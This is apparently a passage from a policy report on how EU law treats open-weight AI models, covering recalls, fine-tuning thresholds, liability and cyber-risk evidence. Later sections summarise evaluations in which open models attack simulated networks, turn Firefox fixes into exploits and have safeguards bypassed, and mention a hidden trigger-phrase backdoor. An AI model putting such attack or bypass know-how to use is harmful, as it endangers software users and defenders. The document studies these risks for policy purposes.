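Meta had a stronger legal position than the company in Lyon would have, because its licence did not allow redistribution. The notices had some effect. Vicuna, a chatbot based on LLaMA, was at first available only as the differences between its weights and Meta's, so users had to get Meta's weights elsewhere. People who wanted to stay within the law took the licence seriously, but others used the leaked files. In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 for anyone to download, which made the leak matter less.

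Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, remained easy to get after its developer deleted the model's page. Runway published the model on Hugging Face in October 2022. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that a dataset used to train Stable Diffusion contained images of child sexual abuse. It urged websites to stop distributing models based on version 1.5 that lacked safeguards, where feasible. Runway deleted its page in August 2024 without a public explanation. Other users soon offered the same weights elsewhere on Hugging Face, and most people who relied on the model only had to change an address in their software.

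Withdrawing a model faster than Runway, which took almost two years, may not help much. In April 2024, researchers at Microsoft released WizardLM-2, then took it down within about a day because they had skipped a required test for toxic output. Users had already downloaded it and put it back online. The largest version carried an Apache 2.0 licence, so commercial hosts could lawfully offer it even after the withdrawal.

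Regulators had more success when they acted against a service. Italy issued an order against DeepSeek's chatbot in January 2025, and in February South Korea's privacy regulator got the company to suspend new downloads of its app. Downloads resumed in April, after DeepSeek changed how it handled personal data. In June, Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the Digital Services Act, which might also apply to model repositories.

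DeepSeek's R1 weights remained available throughout. Microsoft offered the model on its own cloud from January 2025, and the search company Perplexity published a version retrained to answer questions that the Chinese government censors. The privacy measures concerned only DeepSeek's own handling of users' data, so the continued availability of the weights does not mean that the measures failed.

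By contrast, when Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June 2026 because of the US export order, no customer had a copy to fall back on. Cornelißen treats the episode as a warning to European businesses and advises them to design products so that they can change models quickly, and to try out a second provider or a model on their own servers. A business that has downloaded a model can keep running it after the developer withdraws it, which protects the business from losing access but also makes a recall difficult.

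### How much a recall could achieve

Sceptics can point out that criminals, the people a recall of open weights most needs to stop, would keep their copies. Other criminals might learn from news of the order which model to look for. Lawful users would lose the model, including security staff who could have used it to find the hospital's weaknesses before criminals do.

That argument also matters legally, because a measure has to be "appropriate", and EU courts normally ask whether a measure can achieve its aim and whether a milder one would be enough. If the Commission said it wanted to keep the model away from determined attackers, the company in Lyon could reply that a recall cannot do that.

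But a recall doesn't have to reach every copy to be worthwhile, because large models are hard to run at home. For example, loading Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes of weights takes about 20 AI chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each:

1,560 ÷ 80 = 19.5

Most users of such a model therefore run it through a hosting company. If the main hosts removed it, these users would lose access unless they could rent and set up the machines themselves. By contrast, a model with 30 billion parameters, compressed to half a byte per parameter, takes up 15 gigabytes and fits on a good laptop, so removing it from hosting catalogues would stop far less of its use.

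A skilled criminal group can rent 20 chips and run even a very large model itself, so cutting off hosts mostly stops casual misuse. That could still help, because many people who would type a harmful request into a website will not learn to run a server, and a search for the model would no longer lead them to an official page.

How well a recall works depends even more on the kind of harm. If a model often gives dangerous medical advice, the harm grows with the number of people who use it. Most of them would accept a safer version, so removing the faulty one from hosts and products would prevent most of the damage. Copyright infringement is similar, because rightsholders lose more from a popular commercial service than from a hobbyist's copy. But if a few people could use a model to cause a disaster, one surviving copy would be enough for them to do it. A recall of open weights is therefore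 least effective against cyberattacks and biological weapons, which are among the main reasons for the Act's systemic-risk rules and among the dangers most likely to prompt a recall.

This is a reason to use the interim power before release, but recalls are still worth pursuing afterwards. The EU could make them more effective by publishing a register of withdrawn models with their digital fingerprints and requiring large hosts to check uploads against it. Hosts would then know which files the Commission considered dangerous, and commercial users could no longer plead ignorance once a model was listed. Anyone could avoid the check by altering the file, so it would mainly catch people who were not trying to evade it. The register would also make a few websites responsible for enforcing the Commission's decisions, so developers would need a quick way to challenge mistaken entries.

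## Who carries the duties downstream

The EU's exemption relieves only the providers of open models and does not transfer their duties to anyone else. A common objection is that it moves risk from these developers to the people who build on their models. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, sorts everyone involved into model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers. The last three groups keep their own duties and may have less information to meet them with. The rules on modified models and on liability for damage probably affect these groups more than the exemption does.

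### When a modifier becomes a provider

The AI Act does not specify when someone who modifies another developer's model becomes the provider of the modified version. In its guidelines, the European Commission considers that this happens only if the modification significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

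DeepSeek-V3's pre-training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the threshold for modifying it is about 1.1 × 10^24. The model has 37 billion active parameters, which means a modifier would have to train it on roughly 5 trillion tokens to become a provider:

(1.1 × 10^24) ÷ (6 × 37 × 10^9) ≈ 5 × 10^12

An ordinary fine-tune is far smaller. Suppose a software company in Turin has 100,000 questions and answers about Italian tax law, each 1,000 tokens long, and trains the model on them three times:

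6 × (37 × 10^9) × (3 × 10^8) ≈ 6.7 × 10^19 FLOP

That is about 0.002% of the original training compute. The company would need over 16,000 times as much to reach the threshold.

When a modifier cannot know or estimate the original model's training compute, the Commission replaces the threshold with a third of 10^25 FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for others. If DeepSeek had kept V3's token count secret, the Turin company would have become a provider at 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, or about 150 billion tokens. A developer's secrecy can therefore make its modifiers reach the threshold much sooner. No developer, open or closed, has to give modifiers the compute figure, because the documentation that contains it is for the authorities.

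The tax model is far below both thresholds, so if the company publishes it, nobody has to produce new documentation. The company does not have to summarise its tax data, adopt a copyright policy or explain how its version differs from the original, though copyright law still applies to the texts it copied. DeepSeek's duties concern the model that DeepSeek released. A modifier above the threshold would have to document only the modification and the data used for it. It could also claim the open-source exemption for its own release if the new model posed no systemic risk.

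The Commission has good practical reasons for a high threshold. If every fine-tune created a new provider, many thousands of hobbyists and small firms would have to do paperwork for minor changes. A relative threshold also treats large and small models alike, since training a larger model on the same data takes more compute. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the threshold and expects the number to grow.

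However, compute is a poor measure of how much a modification changes a model. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B on 1,000 worked solutions, which took 26 minutes on 16 chips. The model then solved 15 of the 30 problems in a 2024 mathematics competition, up from 8. The chips could have performed at most 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP in that time, less than 0.001% of the compute Alibaba had spent on pre-training. The test was small, but the improvement looks like a significant change in capability.

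The Commission could still treat such a modifier as a provider, because the one-third figure is only indicative. But its FAQ says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they use more than a third of the original compute, so anyone who reads it will reasonably rely on that number.

The rule also leaves a gap near the systemic-risk threshold. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pre-training took about 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP. If another company trained the model on 2 trillion more tokens, the total would reach the threshold of 10^25, because the count includes the compute behind any weights a developer starts from. The company would have used only about 6% of the original compute, so it would not be a provider under the one-third test. DeepSeek would be responsible only for its own total. No one might then have to assess the risks of a model above the threshold, much as California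 could have a frontier model without a frontier developer.

With a closed model, responsibility is more likely to stay with the original developer. If the Turin company had fine-tuned a closed model through the supplier's programming interface, the supplier would still control the weights. The Commission considers that control an important factor in deciding who modified the model. Here responsibility moves downstream because a developer publishes the weights, and it would do so even without an exemption.

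### What Article 25(4) gives integrators

An integrator that builds on an exempt open model cannot demand the information that providers of non-exempt models must supply, but it still has to meet its own duties. A firm that sells a recruitment tool, for example, must manage risks, test accuracy, keep logs and monitor the tool after sale, whatever model it uses.

For high-risk systems, Article 25(4) partly fills the gap. Under the current text in the European Commission's *Article 25*, the maker of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies a part of it must sign a written agreement. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other help the maker needs to comply with the Act.

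The paragraph's open-source exception covers only "tools, services, processes, or components, other than general-purpose AI models". The author of an open program that converts CVs into plain text therefore has no duties to the recruitment firm. Recital 89 only encourages such authors to publish model cards and data sheets. Alibaba, by contrast, would have to help a firm that built the tool on a general-purpose Qwen model, even if the model qualified for the exemption in Article 53. An integrator of an exempt model therefore has no automatic right to documentation, but it may have a right to an agreement that provides much of the same information.

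The July 2026 omnibus strengthened this rule by adding "AI model" to the list of things a third party might supply and by introducing fines. MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* reported during the negotiations that the change would extend cooperation duties to providers of general-purpose models. According to A&O Shearman's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), none of the EU institutions had included the change in its position before the final talks. The amended text published by Osborne Clarke sets the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized firms. Integrators do not benefit yet, because the high-risk duties start in December 2027 at the earliest.

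#### Agreements with strangers

A developer that publishes weights usually doesn't know who builds on them. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, notes that a firm cannot sign an agreement with a supplier it has no relationship with, or with one that doesn't know its product is in use. He proposes that the duty arise only if the two have a direct contract concerning the high-risk system. Otherwise, he argues, rules meant for high-risk systems would spread to suppliers of ordinary digital services. He wrote the paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank, in a series that received support or input from CERRE members including Apple and Microsoft.

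His proposal works well for a search engine that an AI agent consults. It fits open models less well, because someone who downloads weights almost never has a contract with the developer about a particular product. Under his reading, nearly every open-weight developer would escape the duty, even though legislators deliberately excluded general-purpose models from the open-source exception. Under the literal reading, by contrast, a laboratory with ten employees might have to negotiate 500 agreements if 500 European firms built high-risk systems on its model.

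A developer could avoid most of that work by publishing one standard agreement with the test results and known weaknesses that integrators usually need. Schnurr recommends publicly disclosing information that is neither sensitive nor specific to one customer. He would share more sensitive material, such as performance data, privately, and would allow broader requests for components that have more influence on the system's risks. A language model that ranks job applicants would be among the most influential components.

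The duty to have an agreement binds both sides, so an integrator that builds a high-risk system on a downloaded model could also be fined if the developer never replies to its requests for one. A cautious firm might instead choose a closed model, or an open one from a company that sells support. Article 25(4) could then discourage the use of small laboratories' models in hiring, lending and medicine, even though legislators meant it to help firms that use such models.

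Developers might try to avoid the duty by ruling out high-risk uses. For AI systems, Article 25(2) lets the original provider avoid a similar duty by clearly specifying that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. Article 25(4) has no such clause for models, but Schnurr thinks suppliers should be able to exclude high-risk uses in their terms. An open-weight developer that did so in its licence could lose the exemption in Article 53, because the Commission might consider a blanket ban disproportionate. A statement in the model card that the developer did not design the model for such uses would be safer, though it might not be enough to avoid Article 25(4).

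Many integrators get open models through a cloud company, which adds another party. Schnurr proposes passing information along the chain of contracts, with each supplier asking the one before it. But this doesn't work if the cloud company simply downloaded the weights, because it then has no more right to information than anyone else. CERRE (2025) had already described platforms hosting many models as intermediaries that the Act "barely contemplates".

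The Commission has to issue guidelines on Article 25, which could settle some of these questions. The AI Office may also recommend standard contract terms. The sentence that allows this lists tools, services, components and processes but not models, so to cover models the office would probably have to treat them as components.

### Liability when a product causes harm

The EU's new Product Liability Directive determines who must compensate a person injured by a faulty product that reaches the market after 9 December 2026. The AI Act does not settle this, and the Commission's guidelines do not apply to liability law. The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not negligence. Courts can presume a defect or the link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

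The Directive excludes free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. Suppose a company sells an app that suggests insulin doses and runs on a model that a student published as a hobby. The model miscalculates, and a user ends up in hospital. The company is liable under the Directive because it built the model into a commercial product, but the student is not.

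If a large company had published the same model to attract customers for its cloud service, the exclusion would probably not apply, even if the model qualified for the AI Act's exemption. The injured user could then claim against both companies, since the Directive also covers makers of defective components. The disclaimer in an Apache 2.0 licence would not protect the model's developer, because manufacturers cannot limit this liability towards injured people by contract. The developer could still argue that weights are information rather than software, a question the Directive does not clearly resolve.

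| Model in the faulty product | Who is liable to the injured person | Can the integrator recover its costs from the developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source, published non-commercially | Integrator | Not under the Directive |
| Open-weight, published commercially | Integrator, and probably the developer | Perhaps, but with difficulty if the developer has no European assets |
| Closed | Integrator, and probably the developer | Perhaps, depending partly on their contract |

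Missing documentation can hurt the integrator in court. A judge may order the integrator to disclose relevant evidence, and may presume a defect if it refuses. It has to disclose only the evidence it has, but if it knows little about how its model was made, it will find it harder to rebut a presumption. An integrator that uses a closed model might have a contract entitling it to the supplier's help with its defence.

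The Directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, with exceptions for property and data in professional use. It does not cover discrimination or purely financial loss, so a job applicant unfairly rejected by a recruitment tool has to rely on other law, usually against the employer. The Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive but withdrew it in 2025.

The hobbyist exclusion moves the cost of accidents to integrators, but it is a reasonable choice. The integrator earns money from the product, decides whether the model is good enough for the task and can buy insurance. A student who faced claims over every product built with their free model would probably stop publishing.

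### A lighter regime for software stewards

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024, which sets security rules for software and connected devices, has a category that the AI Act lacks, the open-source software steward. A steward is an organisation, other than the manufacturer, that gives sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use. A foundation that maintains a widely used web server is a typical example.

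Stewards must have a cybersecurity policy, cooperate with authorities and, to the extent they are involved in development, report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. They are exempt from the manufacturer's full product assessment and from administrative fines. Manufacturers' reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, while most of the Act applies from December 2027.

Manufacturers must check the open-source components they use. If they find a vulnerability, they must report it to the component's maintainer, and if they write a fix, they must share it. This gives the maintainer something in return for free work and helps everyone else who uses the component. The AI Act has no equivalent rule for an integrator that discovers a dangerous fault in an open model. The integrator can keep the discovery to itself unless another duty, such as reporting a serious incident, applies.

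The Cyber Resilience Act's steward category probably does not cover most open-weight developers. The Act defines open-source software as software with openly shared source code, and a developer can publish weights without the training code. A company that publishes a model to make money would also look more like a manufacturer than a steward. Still, legislators could create a similar category for models. An organisation that maintained an open model would have to keep a contact address, accept fault reports and warn known users, but would not have all the duties of a commercial provider.

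### What integrators can find out

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of how much they disclose about their main models. The average was 40.69, down from 58 a year earlier. Developers of open models scored higher than others on average but fell into two groups. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose models are much more widely used, averaged 30.

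These figures give an average of about 50 for the five open developers and about 35 for the other eight companies. IBM, with 95, accounts for most of the difference, because the other four open developers averaged 39. Publishing weights is therefore a weak predictor of whether a company will publish anything else.

The low scores may exaggerate the gap between the two groups. The researchers had to collect information about DeepSeek and Alibaba themselves, and companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher. The index also measures only public information, so an integrator of a closed model could know more than its supplier's score suggests if the supplier gives customers unpublished documents.

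Companies disclosed least about training data, training compute and what happens after release. AI21 Labs reported in 2024 that training its model took 6 × 10^23 FLOP, but gave no figure in 2025. If its newer model took the same amount, a modifier who could not estimate that compute would become a provider after using 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP on the modification, instead of 2 × 10^23.

Documentation is thinner among the millions of smaller models on Hugging Face, many of which have no model card. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang et al., 2024) examined 32,111 cards and found that developers filled in the training section most consistently and most often left out limitations, evaluation and environmental impact. The sections on evaluation and limitations are the most useful to an integrator because they show how well a model works and where it fails.

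Licence terms also get lost as models move downstream. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt et al., 2025) traced how licences change across 364,000 datasets, 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects. In 35.5% of cases where a model went into an application, the application's developer dropped restrictive terms by choosing a permissive licence.

### Whether inspection can replace documentation

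Defenders of the exemption can reply that integrators of open models need less paperwork because they can examine the model itself. The recruitment firm can run thousands of invented CVs through the model, differing only in the applicant's name, and see whether the scores change. It can fine-tune the model to correct a bias, keep complete logs and stay on one version for years. The supplier of a closed model might limit such tests or replace the model after the firm has finished them.

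The integrator also knows best how the model will be used. Schnurr similarly argues that makers of high-risk systems understand how the parts of their product interact and where customers will use it. Alibaba cannot predict how Qwen will rank nurses for a hospital in Porto, so no general document from Alibaba could replace the integrator's tests.

An integrator can test how a model behaves, but several of its questions concern the model's history. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests used to evaluate its model, so a published score may be misleading. Someone could also have trained the model to misbehave only after a rare phrase that no tester would think to try. As Schnurr points out, suppliers may also know about emerging faults and planned changes. An integrator cannot discover planned changes by running the model.

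Inspecting a model also takes skill and money. A bank can hire a team to do it, while a firm with six employees may have only the model card. If a hundred small firms build recruitment tools on the same model, each may have to pay for a bias test that the developer could have run once, publishing the results.

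## Evidence for treating open models more leniently or more strictly

The case for leniency depends on four claims:

- Publishing a model already gives outsiders most of the information that the lifted duties would provide.
- Open models are less capable than the best closed ones.
- They add little to the risks that closed models and other tools already create.
- Society would lose some of their benefits if developers had to meet the full set of duties.

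Much of the evidence dates from 2026, when open models became far better at hacking, so older judgements about their risks need checking against the newer evidence.

### What outsiders learn from published weights

The Chinese company Z.ai published its model GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, downloaded the weights, ran them on its own servers and published its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) about three weeks after the model's release. CAISI reproduced some of the company's published scores but disagreed with others. Z.ai had placed the model between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding, while CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that Z.ai could not have trained on. CAISI also tested the model on hacking, resistance to hijacking by attackers and refusing harmful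 requests, three areas where Z.ai had published no results.

The EU exemption waives the requirement for technical documentation, which includes evaluation results. In this case, an authority got better results by testing the weights than the developer had offered. Evaluators can be more limited when they have access only to a hosted model. Kimi K3's weights were not yet public when CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it in July, and the joint UK AISI / CAISI (2026) assessment covers only selected tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

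However, government institutes have time to test only a handful of leading models. If a small company publishes a model that nobody else tests, the public may never learn what a proper evaluation would have found. People can also learn little about training data from a model's weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases, and none included the description of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Mozilla campaigns for open source, so it had no reason to make these releases look worse. The transparency argument is therefore strong for the capabilities of famous models but weak for training data, where the EU does not exempt open models from its duties.

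### How far open models trail closed ones

For each major open-weight model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time from the day a publicly available closed model first reached the same score to the day the open model's weights became public. The scores come from the Progress Index, which the model-testing company Artificial Analysis uses to put old and new models on one scale.

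| Open-weight model | Weights published | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 175 |

The lag grows every day until someone publishes a better open model. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. It scored 337, while the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Developers may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private, so the gap between the best model in existence and the best open one is probably wider.

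Other estimates of the lag are mostly longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page of the research group's findings, gives an average of about three months in October 2025. Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months on an index that combines many benchmarks, with a difference in scores about as large as that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI found a lag of about eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

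Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares Z.ai's GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models on hacking alone. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months, as mentioned earlier, down from a range of six to ten months for most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks that each test a particular skill, and the seven-month figure comes from long attacks on simulated company networks. AISI trusts the network comparison less because it has fewer networks than tasks.

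The choice of test explains much of the disagreement. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months when the questions are public, but eight to ten months when they are private. Developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen, so public benchmarks may make open models look better than they are. Estimates differ even for how long open models took to match a single model, GPT-4o. Raschka counts 71 days from its release on 13 May 2024 to the release of Llama 3.1 405B. On the research firm SemiAnalysis's composite score, no open model matched GPT-4o until DeepSeek-V3 in December, seven months after GPT-4o's release.

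#### Why a lag gives warning but not lasting safety

Whichever estimate is right, the lag gives governments and companies time to prepare, because they can see what the best closed model does and expect an open model to do it within the year. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which could build complete software attacks by itself, and gave it only to selected defenders. These defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Five months after the announcement, Anthropic's researchers reported that GLM-5.3, which anyone could download, also had strong cyber capabilities.

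Five months is hardly enough time to make a law, though many programs can be repaired in that time. Even lowering the EU's systemic-risk threshold would take at least three months.

A steady lag is also not evidence that open models are safe, because the ability to break into a network stays harmful after closed models have moved further ahead. The lag is still a good reason to test the strongest closed models early and tell defenders the results.

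### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

The usual reply is that a dangerous ability matters only if people couldn't already get it elsewhere. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues turned this idea into a framework in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They define marginal risk as the risk that open models add to what closed models and existing technology, such as search engines, already make possible. Their method has six steps:

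1. Name a specific threat, including who would carry it out and how.
2. Establish how serious it is without open models.
3. Establish which defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models make the threat worse.
5. Ask how easily defenders could deal with the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues found that most earlier studies of misuse skipped some of these steps. They judged that open models added little risk from automated vulnerability discovery but considerable risk from fake sexual images of real people, which anyone could make at home with an open image generator.

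The framework prevents the common mistake of blaming a model for risk that exists without it. A model that explains how to pick a lock adds almost no risk if a library book explains it equally well. But the added risk depends on the baseline for comparison, and DeepSeek's release policy and California's law use different baselines.

Closed models are also an awkward baseline for judging how much risk an open model adds, as the joint test of Kimi K3 shows. K3 had to attack a simulated company network in 32 steps, starting with access to one part of it. It reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the most capable American models. On a separate test with 41 vulnerabilities in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, it never gained full control, while the best models did so for about 20 of them. But the testers had switched off some of the closed models' safeguards, which an ordinary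 criminal cannot do with the public versions. The fair comparison is with what a criminal could actually use. K3 clearly improved on GLM-5.2, the best open model a month earlier, which had reached only step 11.

K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. With a closed model, the developer may close the attacker's account after the first failure, but someone with a private copy can keep trying. If the true success rate is 10%, the chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts is

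1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88%

The chance would be much lower against a real company that monitors its network, because the simulation had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a path for the attacker. Ten attempts are also too few to estimate the rate precisely.

### Evidence of misuse

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) provides the best recent evidence of what attackers can do with open models. The paper tested GLM-5.3 on the "patch gap", the time between Mozilla publishing the code of a Firefox security fix and users receiving it. During this gap, an attacker can study the fix to work out the flaw. With up to 48 hours per attempt, GLM-5.3 built a web page that read a file from the computer of anyone who visited it. It succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, at a computing cost of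 about $1,000 each.

The experiment needed expert preparation. The researchers spent more than $100,000 on Firefox, including building the test environment, and similar attacks on Chrome failed after they had spent about as much. They make no claim about whether open models will help attackers more than defenders overall. Still, the work once required a skilled team or special access to a closed model. Kapoor and colleagues' 2024 assessment is probably out of date for this threat.

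AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that in another test, by the security firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, but the leading closed models still did better.

Evidence from real attacks is harder to interpret. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had expected criminals to adapt open models, and in an earlier assessment it thought capable ones would make it easier to build specialised tools for attack and defence. On 24 November 2026 it reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers had combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to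 other models. The NCSC said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

Both sides can use this report. If the methods are old and the defences are known, open models have not created a new kind of threat. But marginal risk also depends on the number of attacks. Attackers who can use the same methods against more targets do more damage, and many organisations don't follow good security practice. The resold accounts suggest that some attackers would have switched to closed models if no open ones had been available, though the report doesn't establish how many.

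The same uncertainty applies to the attacks in South Korea, where an attacker broke into several large banks and other financial firms within days in late September and early October. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that the attacker used an open-source Chinese security-testing tool powered by a DeepSeek model. This is evidence that criminals use open models against important targets, but it doesn't show that they needed an open model to succeed.

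Counting known cases of misuse can't settle the matter either. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had linked to malicious activity, so attackers plainly use closed models too. But a company sees only the misuse of its own models, and the law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that more sophisticated attackers may choose open models to avoid monitoring. Closed models will therefore dominate any collection of known cases, even if attackers use open models more.

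### Benefits and the cost of full duties

Open models are often much cheaper than closed ones. AISI compared prices on tasks that pairs of similarly capable models solved every time. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, about 45 times as much as DeepSeek V4-Pro at $0.28. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. AISI used the developers' advertised prices, so an organisation running a model on its own machines might pay more or less. Low prices also help attackers. A full attempt on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model and $1.19 with V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far.

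Open models also put competitive pressure on closed developers. In Mozilla's ranking from 1 September 2026, closed models held the first four places and open models the next four, and the best open model was three points behind the leader at 60% of its price. A customer that finds a closed model too expensive can therefore switch to an open one. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) expects open models to spread mainly in repetitive business tasks, where buyers need a cheap model that is good enough. Airbnb's use of Qwen to help answer guests fits that description.

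Other benefits depend on having the model's weights. AISI lists private hosting, adaptation to particular tasks and a version that no supplier can change or withdraw. Some of its own safety research also requires weights. Mozilla describes a model that runs on a phone and diagnoses diseased cassava plants for East African farmers who have no signal. Security workers benefit too. Ament and colleagues' experiment found a previously unknown flaw in Firefox, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. The safety researcher Henry Papadatos considers this overstated, because a hospital cannot change its methods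 in a week as a ransomware gang can.

These benefits are real, but that doesn't prove that full duties would reduce them. The cassava model is probably too specialised to count as general-purpose under the EU AI Act, so its developer would have none of these duties even without the exemption. Without the exemption, the developer of a general-purpose model would have to do more paperwork and appoint a representative, but users would lose something only if the developer then decided not to publish the model.

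The figures on price, adoption and research don't measure that decision, but indirect evidence suggests that the exemption matters little to large companies. Meta and Moonshot gave up any claim to it to keep some commercial control, releasing Llama 4 and Kimi K3 under licences that fail the EU's test. No law is known to have required Z.ai to delay releasing GLM-5.3's weights, but it held them back for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls and let selected security partners use the model in the meantime, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

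Small developers may respond differently, but a list of published models doesn't include releases that a university group planned and then abandoned. A useful study would follow planned releases as well as completed ones, and compare developers who expected to qualify for an exemption with similar developers who didn't. It would also have to separate duties that are a one-time expense, such as writing documentation, from any that open developers could not meet at all.

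### Arguments for stricter treatment

The case for stricter rules starts from the fact that nobody can undo a release. AISI says that publishing a model with dangerous capabilities creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". If a regulator wrongly delays a harmless model by a month, people lose a month's use of it, but the regulator cannot correct the mistake of allowing a dangerous one.

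Defenders of open models can answer that a released model becomes less dangerous as defences improve. Once Mozilla had fixed the flaw behind the latest Firefox attacks, GLM-5.3 could no longer exploit it against anyone who had updated. Well-maintained software in 2030 should likewise offer fewer easy targets to a hacking model from 2026. This argument is strong for browsers, which update themselves, but weaker for hospital equipment that nobody has updated in years, and it fails for biological weapons, because no software update can protect people from them. Users can also give an old model new tools. The irreversibility of open release therefore justifies the strictest testing where defences improve slowly, but much lighter testing for a model whose worst use is writing spam.

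Safeguards are also in dispute. The House committee says that anyone can strip them from Z.ai's newest model for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. Attackers often don't need to remove them. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but none of ten tasks that involved building an attack step by step. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did, although CAISI measured only whether it answered and in how much detail, not whether it was correct. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, using simple techniques that failed against Claude. Anthropic sells Claude and so has an interest in this comparison, but the government tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 support the same conclusion.

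Open developers can reply that no safeguard reliably separates attack from defence. Ament and colleagues presented their Firefox attack as a security exercise, as an honest researcher might. A closed model that refused everyone who made such a request would hamper the people who repair software. Closed developers partly solve this problem by checking who their customers are and giving trusted defenders more access. Z.ai did the same for two weeks but could not continue once the weights were public. Open developers can still leave dangerous material out of training, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro, though this makes the model somewhat less useful to defenders.

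Stricter rules could also make up for the developer's inability to monitor how people use its model. The strongest objection is that many people use large open models through hosting companies, which could notice an attack in progress, close the account and warn the victim. In the Firefox experiment, however, no company that supplied GLM-5.3, including Z.ai, blocked or questioned the work, though hosts may have had little reason to look. Requiring large hosts to monitor use would give the task to companies that can do it, but like a recall, it would mostly stop casual misuse. Only a decision made before publication could have made a difference against a well-funded group with its own copy of the model.
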